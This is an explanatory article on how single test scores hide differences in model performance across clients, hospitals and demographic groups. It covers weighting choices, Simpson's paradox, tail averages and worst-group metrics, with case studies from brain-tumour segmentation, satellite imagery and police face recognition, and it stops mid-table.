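# Evaluating a Model Across Differing User Populations: What a Single Test Score Hides

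## What does a single test score average over?

Model evaluation measures how well a trained model does its task. A model is a program that has learned from examples to turn an input into an output, such as a chest X-ray into a diagnosis or a half-typed sentence into a guess at the next word. Developers commonly summarize its quality in a single number, the share of correct outputs on a fixed set of test cases. But the people and institutions that use the model have different data. A hospital with old scanners and elderly patients produces different images from a children's clinic, and the same model may do well on one and badly on the other. Researchers who study evaluation across user populations ask how large such differences are, how to measure them, and what a test on some users implies about the rest.

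### From test set to score

Most evaluation rests on the holdout method. Developers divide their data into a *training set*, from which the model learns, and a *test set*, which they keep back until the model is finished. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains that if developers test many models on the same set and keep the best scorer, its test error understates its true error. A *loss* function gives each output a number for how wrong it is. The simplest loss is 0 for a correct answer and 1 for an incorrect one. Its mean over the test set is the error rate, and *accuracy* is one minus the error rate.

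When researchers agree on a task, a dataset and a metric, and post results on a public leaderboard, they have a *benchmark*. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, give the example of MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits on which current methods reach about 99.87% accuracy. The test error of a model *h* is a plain mean over the *n* test items:

$$\hat R(h) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(h(x_i), y_i)$$

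Here $x_i$ is an input, $y_i$ the right answer and $\ell$ the loss. Freiesleben and Zezulka also give conditions under which this mean is a sound estimate of the expected error on new data. The test items must be independent of the model, there must be enough of them, and they must be drawn independently from the same distribution.

The last condition can hold even when the data come from several different populations. Suppose a developer collects records from ten hospitals and shuffles them together. A record picked at random from the pool is a draw from one distribution, the mixture of all ten, so the score can be an excellent estimate of the average error over that mixture. That average weights each hospital by the number of records it happened to supply, and the error at any single hospital may be far from it.

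### Clients and their distributions

The vocabulary for separating the mixture into its parts comes from federated learning, a way of training one model on data that stay where they are. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced it for mobile phones. A central server sends the current model to a random selection of phones, called clients. Each phone adjusts the model using its own photos or typed text and returns only the update. The server averages the updates into a new model, and the next round begins. McMahan and colleagues stressed that any one user's data are unrepresentative of the population, and that heavy users hold much more data than light ones. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) widened the definition to include organisations, typically between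 2 and 100 medical or financial institutions, whereas the phone version might involve up to ten billion devices. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) reports that by 2024 Google, Apple and Meta all had such systems in production, and that Google had trained and launched more than thirty language models for its phone keyboard this way.

Here, a *client* is any unit with its own data distribution, called its *local distribution*. A hospital's local distribution covers its patients and the machines that scan them. For a region in a satellite survey, it covers the local buildings, crops and light. For a chatbot user, it covers the questions that person types, including their dialect and subjects. This definition doesn't require federated training. A company that holds all its data on one server still serves users who differ, and Yuan, Morningstar and colleagues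 (2021), in *What Do We Mean by Generalization in Federated Learning?*, note that their analysis applies there too. A *population* is a set of clients or people considered together, such as the hospitals of one country.

Yuan and colleagues describe the data as the outcome of two draws. The first picks a client from a *meta-distribution*, which is a distribution over local distributions. The second picks an example from that client's local distribution. In the Federated EMNIST dataset, each client is a writer, so the first draw picks a person and the second picks a character that person wrote. Real clients differ in more than how often each answer occurs. Two writers may use every digit equally often and still form their sixes differently. When Yuan and colleagues plotted the images, those of a single real writer clustered tightly. They also divided the same images among artificial clients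 that differed only in their mix of digits, and each artificial client's images spread out much as the whole dataset did.

The average loss a model would have on unlimited data from one client is the *client risk*. For client *c* with local distribution $D_c$ it is

$$R_c(h) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_c}\left[\ell(h(x), y)\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the expected value, the long-run average over draws. A test on a client's own data gives an estimate of this quantity. Yuan and colleagues then average a second time, over clients drawn from the meta-distribution $\mathcal{P}$:

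$$F(h) = \mathbb{E}_{c\sim\mathcal{P}}\left[\rho_c \, R_c(h)\right]$$

$\rho_c$ is the *client weight*, which sets how much client *c* counts. The inner average is over one client's examples, and the outer average is over clients. An ordinary test score combines the two into one sum, which leaves the weights implicit.

How literally to take the outer draw depends on the case. Yuan and colleagues consider it most natural for phones, where clients are so numerous that the ones at hand resemble a sample. A health service with ten hospitals has a fixed list, and if the only goal is to measure how the model does at those ten, the outer average can run over the list. The meta-distribution is needed when someone wants to draw conclusions about an eleventh hospital. Clients that contributed training data may also get better results than clients that did not, a difference Yuan and colleagues call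 the participation gap.

### Two averages from the same results

Suppose a model is tested on ten clients. One has 9,100 test items, and the model gets 98% of them right. The other nine have 100 items each, and the model gets 60% right for each client.

| | Items per client | Accuracy | Correct answers in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large client | 9,100 | 98% | 8,918 |
| Nine small clients | 100 | 60% | 540 |

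The *pooled score* is the share of all items answered correctly, 9,458 out of 10,000, or 94.6%. The *client-averaged score* is the mean of the ten clients' own scores, (98 + 9 × 60) / 10, or 63.8%. Both figures are correct and describe the same model. The pooled score is the chance that the model is right on an item picked at random from the test set, while the client-averaged score is the accuracy to expect at a client picked at random.

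In the two-level formula the difference lies wholly in $\rho_c$. Setting every weight to 1 gives the client-averaged score. Setting each weight in proportion to the client's number of items (9.1 for the large client and 0.1 for each small one, so that the mean weight is still 1) gives the pooled score. The distance between the two has a simple form. If $n_c$ is the number of items at client *c*, $a_c$ the accuracy there and $\bar n$ the mean number of items, then

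$$\text{pooled} - \text{client-averaged} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(n_c, a_c)}{\bar n}$$

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive when larger clients tend to have higher accuracy. In the example it comes to 30.8 percentage points. If size and accuracy were unrelated the two scores would agree, however much the clients differed among themselves, so agreement between them is no proof that all clients fare alike. And if the small clients were the well-served ones, the pooled score would be the lower of the two.

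The choice can also change which model looks better. A second model might be right 94% of the time at the large client and 90% at each small one. Its pooled score would be 93.6%, a point below the first model's, but its client-averaged score would be 90.4%, more than 26 points above the first model's. A developer who looks only at pooled scores would pick the first model and give nine out of ten clients four times the error rate they would have had with the second.

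Neither average equals the 60% that nine of the ten clients get. Seeing this requires the spread of results across clients, or a measure for the worst-served clients.

### Who sets the weights

The formula does not determine the right weights, and researchers have chosen them differently depending on what they wanted to know. McMahan and colleagues trained their phone models to minimise a loss that weights each client by its number of examples. *Certifiably Robust Model Evaluation in Federated Learning under Meta-Distributional Shifts* (Najafi, Mahdizadeh Sani and Farnia, 2025) uses the plain mean over clients for evaluation. A keyboard maker who wants fewer typing errors overall has good reason to weight every word equally. A regulator deciding whether hospitals may rely on a device has better reason to weight every hospital equally, or to look at where the device performs worst.

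Even the keyboard maker should be careful with the pooled score, because the number of test items from a client often reflects how easy its data were to collect. Weighting the same ten results by real use gives a third figure, which is arguably the one the maker wanted. If the nine small clients in the example accounted for half of all real use, the model would be right 79% of the time.

*Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages* (Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig, 2021) makes the choice of what to average over explicit by giving each language a weight proportional to $n^\tau$, where *n* is its number of speakers. With τ = 1 every speaker counts equally, with τ = 0 every language does, and values in between are compromises. The paper covers published results on six tasks, including translation and speech synthesis, and most tasks scored substantially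 higher when speakers counted equally than when languages did. Some of the difference came from languages that nobody had tested. The established question-answering benchmarks covered at most 17 of the world's roughly 6,500 languages, so that task scored very low when languages counted equally. Language technology has changed a great deal since 2021, but the same weighting method works as well for hospitals or phones as for languages.

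The same arithmetic applies to benchmarks divided by question type. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 2,876 visual questions that people find easy. Two of the seven categories supply 70.9% of the questions, and the largest category is about eleven times the size of the smallest. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, solved 65.6% of all questions within three attempts, but 31.7% of those in Grounding, a category made up mostly of counting tasks. Su and colleagues kept the categories unequal because trimming the large ones would have meant discarding valid questions, and they also reported results for each category. Question categories are not clients, but a user who mainly needs things counted has a local distribution full of counting tasks, so the overall score of 65.6% does not describe how well the model works for that user.

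The weights matter more on some benchmarks than on others. In *The Flaw of Averages*, Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025) studied 19 multiple-choice benchmarks for language models, thinning out the over-represented topics and recomputing the accuracies. Accuracy stayed comparatively stable on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, but often changed by a statistically significant amount on PubMedQA, which covers medical research. Instead of fixing the weights in advance, a benchmark can let users supply their own. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) treats a benchmark result as a list of separate risks that each user combines with chosen weights, and mentions a prototype leaderboard where users can do this for different kinds of prompt.

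Some clients have a weight of zero because the makers of the test left them out. Datasets for testing recommendation systems, which suggest books or places to visit, usually contain only users with enough recorded activity, so occasional users have no influence on the score. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, audited ten widely used benchmarks and found that seven excluded between 20% and 99.97% of the units they could have evaluated. The units range from scientific papers to pairs of a user and a product, so the percentages are not comparable. Excluding units does not always change which model scores higher. When Li restored the missing entries to one benchmark, a network of word meanings, only one of fifteen comparisons between models reversed. Reweighting the remaining data cannot show in advance whether a comparison would reverse, because those data contain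 nothing about the excluded units.

### Reporting each population separately

*Disaggregated evaluation* means measuring and reporting performance separately for each population. Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, illustrate the need for it with a test set of 100 cases, 90 from one group and 10 from another. A system that is right on every case from the first group and wrong on every case from the second has an accuracy of 90%. As a precedent, they cite the U.S. Food and Drug Administration's requirement that clinical-trial results be reported separately by race, gender and age.

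Machine-learning researchers were slow to adopt the practice. In *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice*, Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2022) reviewed 200 language and vision papers from leading conferences between 2017 and 2021 and found that they rarely broke down their metrics. The reviewers attributed this partly to the papers' purpose. Researchers can use an average score on a shared test set to check whether a new learning method beats an old one, but someone about to install the model in a clinic needs more detail.

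The method is simple, but someone has to choose the groups. If a model fails at one hospital whose patients are of ordinary age and sex, a table of scores by age and sex won't show the failure. When the clients are known, an evaluator can report on them directly. Yuan and colleagues recommend publishing the distribution of scores across clients along with the average, and Najafi and colleagues work with the share of clients whose loss reaches a given threshold. In the ten-client example, 90% of clients have an error rate of at least 30%, even though the pooled score is 94.6%.

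Finer divisions also leave fewer cases in each group. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) deals with groups of fewer than 25 observations, which arise quickly even in moderately large test sets once evaluators combine attributes such as age and sex. A hundred items per client are plenty to establish a gap of 38 points but too few to tell a client at 60% from one at 65%.

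## How can a good average coexist with severe failures?

### Small groups barely move the score

A pooled score does limit how badly a model can serve any one group, but for a small group the limit is loose. Suppose a group supplies a share *w* of the test cases, and the model's error rate is $e_g$ on that group and $e_r$ on everyone else. The pooled error rate is then

$$e = w\,e_g + (1-w)\,e_r$$

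Because $e_r$ can't be below zero, the group's error rate can be at most

$$e_g \le \frac{e}{w}$$

If a model is 95% accurate overall, its error rate can be up to 10% on a group that makes up half the cases, and up to 25% on a group that makes up a fifth. It can be wrong on every case in a group that makes up 5%. Higher accuracy only reduces the maximum size of such a group, to one case in a thousand at 99.9% accuracy.

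This dilution also distorts choices between versions of a model. If an update raises accuracy by one point for 95% of the cases and lowers it by 18 points for the other 5%, the pooled score still rises by 0.05 points. A developer who accepts every update that raises the pooled score can therefore lower a small group's accuracy with each release.

*Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) applies the point to surveys in which language models replace human respondents, and advises researchers to report the worst group's score alongside the average. It also warns that a model might reproduce a minority's mean opinion while erasing the disagreement within that minority. A separate score for each group would not reveal this, because each score is itself an average.

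### Equal means with different tails

Suppose 100 clients each have the same number of test items, so the pooled and client-averaged scores are the same. Model A is right 90% of the time for every client. Model B is right 99% of the time for 90 clients and 9% of the time for the other ten. B's mean is also 90%, since (90 × 99 + 10 × 9) / 100 = 90.

Models A and B make the same total number of errors, so the mean doesn't show that there is a choice to make between them. A regulator who must approve one model for all 100 clients would prefer A. But if the ten clients that B fails can be identified in advance, B may be the better choice, because those ten can use something else while the other 90 get a tenth of A's error rate.

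In *Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning*, Li, Sanjabi and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier on vehicle data from a network of sensors, first with the ordinary objective and then with one that raised each device's loss to a power, so that badly served devices counted for more. Average accuracy barely changed, from 87.3% to 87.7%, but accuracy on the worst tenth of devices rose from 43.0% to 69.9%. The best tenth lost 1.7 points. The trade-off was less favourable on a synthetic dataset, where the worst tenth gained about 12 points and the average fell by nearly two.

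### Better for every kind of client, yet lower overall

An average can also rank two models in the wrong order. Suppose clients are either easy or hard, and model C is better than model D on both.

| | Accuracy on easy clients | Accuracy on hard clients | Share of its clients that were hard | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 95% | 70% | 80% | 75.0% |
| Model D | 93% | 65% | 20% | 87.4% |

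C's overall score is 0.2 × 95 + 0.8 × 70 = 75%, and D's is 0.8 × 93 + 0.2 × 65 = 87.4%. C scores higher with both easy and hard clients but trails by 12.4 points overall because most of its clients were hard. This is *Simpson's paradox*, which *Finding Non-Redundant Simpson's Paradox from Multidimensional Data* (2025) defines as a relationship between two variables that reverses when one divides the population into subpopulations. A related, milder effect is Yule's association paradox, in which a difference appears in the total but not within the subpopulations. For example, if C and D both scored 95% on easy clients and 70% on hard ones, D would still lead by 90% to 75%.

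The reversal depends on the two models having different weights. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) calls a comparison fair only if both sides use the same weights, and points out that Simpson's paradox is then mathematically impossible. If C is ahead on every kind of client, any weighted average of its leads must be positive. Here C would lead by 2 points if all clients were easy, by 5 if all were hard, and by something in between for any shared mixture. An evaluator who knows each client's kind can therefore average both models' scores over the same reference mix, a calculation that *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) describes for comparisons between subgroups.

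This kind of reversal can occur when each model is scored on the clients it happened to serve, as with products in use or systems at different hospitals, but not when every model answers the same benchmark questions. It can also occur when someone tracks a single model over time. The model may improve for every kind of client while its overall score falls, because clients who are harder to serve have joined.

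Coding agents, which write software and submit it for review, provide a partial example. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) analysed 7,156 proposed code changes from five agents, dating mostly from 2025. Project maintainers accepted 77.9% of the proposals from OpenAI's Codex and 71.9% of those from Anthropic's Claude Code. But more than half of Claude Code's proposals were for new features, against 29% of Codex's, and maintainers accept new features less often than documentation. Claude Code had the highest acceptance rate of the five for both features (72.6%) and documentation (92.3%), though Codex was ahead on bug fixes, so the ranking reverses only for some types of work. The evidence for this reversal is also thin. The data contain only 139 proposals from Claude Code, fewer than 20 of them for documentation, and no difference involving Claude Code passed the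 significance test. The data do show that the agents had very different workloads, which makes the overall rates a poor guide to ability.

In the best-known case of the paradox, described in *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (2022), the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants in autumn 1973. Yet most of the departments shown admitted women at a higher rate than men. The overall rates reflected differences in how many men and women applied to each department. As the paper observes, the conclusion depends on how finely one divides the applicants, so the divided figures are not automatically the right ones. A split by difficulty is informative if the difficulty is a property of the clients and doesn't depend on the model. If a hospital calls a case "hard" because the model itself flagged it, comparing two models on their "hard" cases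 means comparing them on different patients.

### Errors in opposite directions

On some measures, a model's errors in opposite directions can cancel out when groups are pooled. A risk model is *calibrated* if, among the people to whom it assigns a risk of 20%, about 20% go on to have the outcome. Suppose a model assigns 20% to everyone in two groups of 1,000 patients, and the true rates are 10% and 30%. The model looks perfectly calibrated on the pooled data because it predicts 400 cases and 400 occur. Yet it doubles the risk of the first group and understates that of the second by a third. If doctors treat patients whose predicted risk exceeds 15%, they treat all 1,000 patients in the first group, whose true risk is below the cut-off. If the cut-off is 25%, they leave all 1,000 patients in the second group untreated, although their true risk is above it.

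Errors cannot cancel in this way when the loss is never negative, but the average loss may still give little warning. The mean squared difference between prediction and outcome (1 for illness, 0 for none) is 0.16 for this model. A model that assigned each group its true rate would score 0.15. Without that comparison, a score of 0.16 would give no reason to suspect that the predicted risks were wrong for every patient.

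A model can produce more false alarms but fewer misses for one group and still have about the same accuracy. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) examined a model that looks for enlarged hearts on chest X-rays. For Black patients, its *sensitivity*, the share of true cases it detects, was 0.13 above the average, and its *specificity*, the share of healthy patients it clears, was 0.05 below. Accuracy differed by only 0.03. A table of accuracies would barely show that the model was noticeably more likely to report an enlarged heart in these patients, whether or not they had one. In another subgroup, which the researchers found by a search rather than from patient records, sensitivity was 0.984 and specificity 0.017. The model labeled almost every image positive, but a ranking by sensitivity alone would have put that subgroup at the top.

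*Why Aggregate Accuracy is Inadequate for Evaluating Fairness* (Alsayed, 2026) describes a classifier with an overall accuracy of 75.47% whose miss rate ranged from 11% in one age group to 50% in another. Alsayed founded an AI-assurance firm, so he has a commercial interest in the subject.

An average can also hide harm caused by a change to a model. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) tested whether training language models to reduce one kind of bias made other kinds worse. The pooled results showed no harm, but separate results for each context showed significant deterioration in ambiguous contexts for physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability. The paper describes this as Simpson's paradox. If the questions were the same before and after training, though, each context had the same weight in both averages, so a strict reversal was impossible. It is more likely that results from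 other contexts diluted or offset the losses.

### Figures that show the spread

Models A and B have the same mean score, so distinguishing them requires a statistic that reflects how scores are distributed across clients. B looks very different depending on which statistic is used.

| Accuracy across the 100 clients | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 90% | 90% |
| Standard deviation | 0 points | 27 points |
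| 5th percentile | 90% | 9% |
| 20th percentile | 90% | 99% |
| Worst client | 90% | 9% |
| Mean of the worst 10% of clients | 90% | 9% |
| Mean of the worst 20% of clients | 90% | 54% |

The *standard deviation* measures how far clients typically lie from the mean. If $a_c$ is the accuracy at client *c*, $\bar a$ the mean over clients and *K* the number of clients, it is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K}(a_c-\bar a)^2}$$

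B scores 9 points above its mean for ninety clients and 81 points below it for ten, so its standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.9\times 81 + 0.1\times 6561} = 27$ points. The formula squares each score's distance from the mean, so it doesn't distinguish high scores from low ones. A much worse model that scored 1% for ninety clients and 91% for ten would also have a standard deviation of 27 points.

A low standard deviation between clients' scores may mean that the model does badly for nearly all of them. *FedPCD* (Irshaid, Varam and AlHajri, 2026) compared ways of training one image classifier for 100 simulated clients. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories, Agnostic Federated Learning, a method designed to protect the worst-served clients, had the lowest spread in all six settings. Its accuracy was between 5.64% and 14.55%, while the best method's was between 18.33% and 36.47%.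 In the setting where Agnostic Federated Learning did best, its worst tenth of clients got 8.48%, compared with 27.70% under the best method. *CRAFT* (2026) describes the same problem on CIFAR-100 with ordinary federated training, where the clients' scores were close together because most of them were near zero.

The gap between a model's overall score and its worst group's score has a related weakness, since it can shrink when the overall score falls. In *CIFA*, Aslam, Alsayed and colleagues (2026) tried several remedies on a model that labels photographs of faces as male or female. The remedy with the smallest gap, 16.68 points, brought the worst group's accuracy to 72.73%. Another left a gap of 18.51 points but raised the worst group's accuracy to 74.19% and had higher overall accuracy. Each result comes from one training run, so the ranking might change on a repeat, but the remedy with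 the smallest gap clearly can differ from the one that is best for the worst group.

A *percentile across clients* is the score below which a given percentage of clients fall. B's failure is clear at the 5th percentile but doesn't show at the 20th, where B looks better than A. The 10th percentile falls on the boundary, because the tenth-lowest score is 9% and the eleventh-lowest is 99%. A common rule takes the tenth-lowest score, and another interpolates between the two to get 90%. *Federated Learning with Superquantile Aggregation for Heterogeneous Data* (Pillutla, Laguel and colleagues, 2021) uses a definition that gives 99%. Such an extreme case is rare with real data, but it shows how much a single client can change the result when scores jump. A percentile also doesn't reflect how low the scores below it are. B's ten failing clients could drop from 9% to zero without changing the 20th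 percentile.

The *worst-group score* is the lowest score of any group, and is called the worst-client score when each group is one client. It reveals the problem with B, but it would be the same if one client were failing instead of ten. It also depends on a single client's data, which may include only a few examples. In *Conflict, Feasibility, Faithfulness, Displacement* (2026), which reports most of the figures in the table, some clients had only 21 test images of pets, so one prediction changed a client's accuracy by almost five points. *Perplexity Predicts Protection* (2026) reports the tenth percentile beside the minimum for this reason.

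That paper also describes a problem with scoring each client only on its own data. If those data contain a single class, a model that always predicts that class gets a perfect score without having learned anything, and the client appears to be among the best served. The researchers therefore also scored each client's classes on a test set shared by all clients, where such a model produces a false positive for every example of another class.

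### The tail average

The *tail average* is the mean loss over the worst-served fraction α of clients. Let $L_c$ be the loss at client *c*, here its error rate, and let $L_{(1)} \ge L_{(2)} \ge \dots$ be the same losses in descending order. If αK is a whole number, the tail average is

$$T_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha K}\sum_{i=1}^{\alpha K} L_{(i)}$$

For B with α = 20%, the worst twenty clients are ten with an error rate of 91% and ten with an error rate of 1%. Their mean error rate is 46%, so their mean accuracy is 54%. Setting α to 100% gives the ordinary mean, and as α shrinks towards zero, the tail average approaches the loss of the worst client. The tail average is called the *conditional value-at-risk* in finance, and Pillutla and colleagues call it the *superquantile*.

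A second formula also works when αK is not a whole number:

$$T_\alpha = \min_{\eta}\left\{\eta + \frac{1}{\alpha K}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\max(L_c-\eta,\,0)\right\}$$

Here η is a cut-off, and the minimum occurs where a fraction α of clients have losses above it (or at it, if there are ties). For B and α = 20%, the cut-off is 1%. Ten clients exceed it by 90 points each, an average of 9 points over all 100 clients. Dividing by 0.2 gives 45 points, and adding the 1% cut-off gives 46% again.

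Pillutla and colleagues also write the tail average as a worst case over weights. $T_\alpha$ is the largest weighted average loss possible when the clients' weights add up to one and none exceeds 1/(αK). With α = 20%, no client may count for more than five times its ordinary share, so the tail average is the mean loss under the least favourable shift in the mix of clients within that limit.

So no group making up at least a fraction α of the clients can have a mean loss above $T_\alpha$. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) builds its method on this property. This limit is tighter than the dilution limit *e*/*w* because it uses the individual scores, not just their mean. With an overall mean error of 10%, the dilution limit for a group with a fifth of the clients is 50% under either model. The tail average lowers that limit to 46% for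 B and 10% for A.

An evaluator can also set the acceptable loss first, then find the smallest group share for which the guarantee holds. If the highest acceptable error rate is 25%, that share is 37.5% for B, so someone worried about smaller groups has no assurance. For A, groups of any size meet this limit. The calculation is easy only because each client's error rate is known. When the groups are unlabelled or defined by continuous attributes, the evaluator must first estimate the losses.

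The tail average hides differences between clients in the tail. Five clients at 0% and five at 18% would give the same 9% as B's ten. The average also depends on α. B's figure is 9% for the worst tenth of clients and 54% for the worst fifth, so an evaluator should choose α before seeing the results or report the figure for several values. Each client's loss is also a mean over its own cases, so a hospital outside the tail may still have a ward where the model fails.

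### Why the worst group depends on the grouping

A group's accuracy is a weighted average of the accuracies of its parts, so at least one part does no better than the whole. Dividing groups further can therefore lower the worst-group score or leave it unchanged, but never raise it. If each case is its own group, any model that makes a mistake has a worst-group accuracy of zero.

Crossing two attributes can uncover failures that neither attribute shows alone. Suppose four groups of patients are equally large:

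| | Men | Women | Men and women together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 95% | 65% | 80% |
| 50 and over | 65% | 95% | 80% |
| All ages | 80% | 80% | 80% |

A model's errors can show no difference by age or by sex, yet still differ between groups defined by both. Li, Namkoong and Xia give a real example of how combining attributes matters, using a model that predicts the right dose of warfarin, a blood thinner. Its errors varied much more between groups defined by age and race together than between groups defined by either alone.

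Aslam and colleagues report that the unmodified face classifier was 92.34% accurate overall on the UTKFace dataset. When they grouped the photographs by one visual condition at a time, the lowest accuracy was 86.59%, for brightly lit faces. When they combined visual conditions with demographic attributes, the lowest accuracy was 65.91%. They divided brightness and image quality into low, medium and high at quantiles of the data, and other cut-offs would have produced different groups. The results also depend on the minimum group size, which they set to avoid judging the model on a handful of photographs.

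More groups also mean more chances for one to score badly by luck. *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) shows that the expected worst-group accuracy falls as the number of groups grows, even if all groups' accuracies come from the same distribution. Its datasets cross object types with visual styles, so eight of each make 64 groups. The researchers suggest using the mean accuracy of the three worst groups, a tail average over groups. With 64 groups, choosing between models by this mean almost always led to fairer results.

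A worst-group score can also hide changes in which group is worst. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) examined classifiers that return a set of possible answers and measured how often the set contained the right one. When each of four groups had its own threshold, the group that most often came last did so in only 30% to 41% of evaluations, compared with the 25% expected by chance. The researchers therefore reported the worst score without naming a worst group.

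## What have tests of real systems, site by site and group by group, found?

Four tests of real systems broke down an overall score by hospital, region or demographic group. The tumour and satellite tests examined research models that nobody depended on at the time. The face-search and sepsis tests examined products that police forces and hospitals were already using.

### Brain tumours at 32 institutions

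The Federated Tumor Segmentation (FeTS) challenge is a competition in outlining glioblastomas, an aggressive brain tumour, on MRI scans. Zenk, Baid and colleagues (2025), in *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms*, describe the 2022 round, in which the organisers ran 41 models on 2,625 cases from 32 institutions on six continents. The institutions kept the scans on their own servers. The models were trained on a public collection of 1,251 cases, and most of the 32 institutions had contributed nothing to it.

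Each model had to mark three overlapping regions: the whole tumour including the swelling around it, the tumour core, and the "enhancing" part that lights up after an injection of contrast agent. The score for a region is the Dice coefficient, which compares the set of points the model marked, $\hat Y$, with the set an expert marked, $Y$:

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\,|Y\cap\hat Y|}{|Y|+|\hat Y|}$$

If the model and the expert each mark 100 points and 90 of those points are the same, the score is 0.9. Human experts who outline the same tumours score about 0.83 against one another, averaged over the three regions.

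By that standard, the models did well overall. The top-ranked model's median score was above 0.9 at most institutions, including many it had never seen data from. But most models scored lower at several institutions, including numbers 11, 16, 10 and 30, usually on the tumour core and the enhancing part. Zenk and colleagues call the drops in these institutions' mean scores moderate. The worst results were on individual scans where the model's outline was plainly wrong, and these occurred both at institutions that had supplied training data and at others that had not.

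The leading models scored similarly at any one institution, but their scores varied far more between institutions. A hospital with poor results would therefore have gained little by switching to another leading model. The competition accounted for this variation by ranking the models within each institution, then weighting the institutions equally. It left out four institutions because technical faults had kept many of the models from running there.

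The organisers looked at badly scored scans from the part of the test set they could see and found three recurrent mistakes:

- Some models marked bright areas caused by another disease as swelling from the tumour.
- They missed small enhancing spots that were separate from the main tumour.
- Where the dead tissue inside a tumour had no clear edge, they marked seemingly random patches of it.

These mistakes explain individual failures but not why institution 11 did worse than the institutions near it in the table. The organisers had too few details about the scanners and patients to explain the difference.

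Some low scores were caused by errors in the experts' annotations. One of the organisers checked 1,201 cases from 16 institutions and found major annotation errors, such as empty outlines or duplicate scans, in 125 (10.4%). In 43 cases the annotators had marked blood as enhancing tumour. Removing the faulty cases did not change the results significantly, possibly because the training data contained the same kinds of error. Many of the hospitals also made their reference outlines by correcting drafts from earlier models, so a new model that produces similar outlines could score well even where an independent expert would have disagreed with it.

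### Satellite images of Africa

A breakdown by population can also go out of date. In FMoW-WILDS, a benchmark in the *WILDS* collection (2021), a model must classify how a building or piece of land in a satellite image is used, choosing from 62 categories such as airports and hospitals. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, who put the collection together, trained a model on images from 2002 to 2012 and tested it on images from 2016 and 2017. It was right 53.0% of the time overall, but only 32.3% of the time in Africa, its lowest accuracy in any of the five regions.

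On images from the training years that it had not seen, the model did about as well in Africa as elsewhere, and a table by region published when the model was finished would have correctly shown this. The gap of more than 20 points appeared only on later images. It's unclear from the scores whether the buildings, the image quality or the mix of categories had changed most.

Larger models raised the overall and worst-region scores without closing the gap between them. In *Model soups* (2022), Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues averaged several fine-tuned copies of a large pretrained image model. On the later images, the combined model scored about 70% overall and about 48% in the worst region. The worst-region score had risen by some 15 points but was still more than 20 points below the overall score.

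### Face recognition before the police test

The best-known test of this kind is *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial products that label a face as male or female. They used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. Overall accuracy ranged from about 88% to 94%. All three products did worst on darker-skinned women, mislabeling between 20.8% and 34.7% of them, while none mislabeled more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

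Police use face recognition for a different task, identifying people. The following year the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms from 99 vendors. ID Tech Wire reports that African American women were the group most likely to receive a false match when an algorithm searched a whole database, and that some algorithms were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men. The algorithms varied widely, so a finding about one product is weak evidence about another.

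### The UK police database search

British police can use facial recognition software to compare a picture of an unknown person, perhaps from a security camera, with the custody photographs in the Police National Database. The database holds more than 19 million photographs, according to Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands "Urgent Clarity" on Facial Recognition Bias Claims* reports an estimated 25,000 searches a month. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, the national measurement institute, to test the software and published the results in December 2025.

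The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes searches for 401 volunteers, most of them actors and extras, in a database of about 180,000 custody photographs. The database held roughly 30,000 photographs of each sex in each of three ethnic groups (Asian, Black and White). The volunteer's own photograph was in the database for 3,513 searches, and the software ranked it first in 3,510 of them (99.91%), with practically no difference between groups.

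This near-perfect score covers only searches for people who are in the database. If the person isn't there, every photograph the software returns is of someone else. To limit such false matches, the operator can set a threshold, and the software then returns only photographs with a similarity score above it. The laboratory ran another 3,914 searches for volunteers whose photographs it had left out of the database. At a threshold of 0.9, there were no false matches, but the software found the right person in only 91.9% of searches for people in the database. At 0.8, it found the right person in 99.0% of those searches and returned a false match in 2.7% of the searches for absent people. Results at these settings differed greatly between groups.

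| | Right person found (threshold 0.9) | False match (threshold 0.8) | False match (threshold 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 91.9% | 2.7% | 32.6% |
| Asian women | 96.9% | 3.0% | 48.0% |
| Asian men | 99.0% | 5.3% | 38.6% |
| Black women | 90.1% | 9.9% | 71.6% |
| Black men | 83.0% | 0.4% | 26.8% |
| White women | 92.1% | 0.1% | 14.9% |
| White men | 90.5% | 0.0% | 8.4% |

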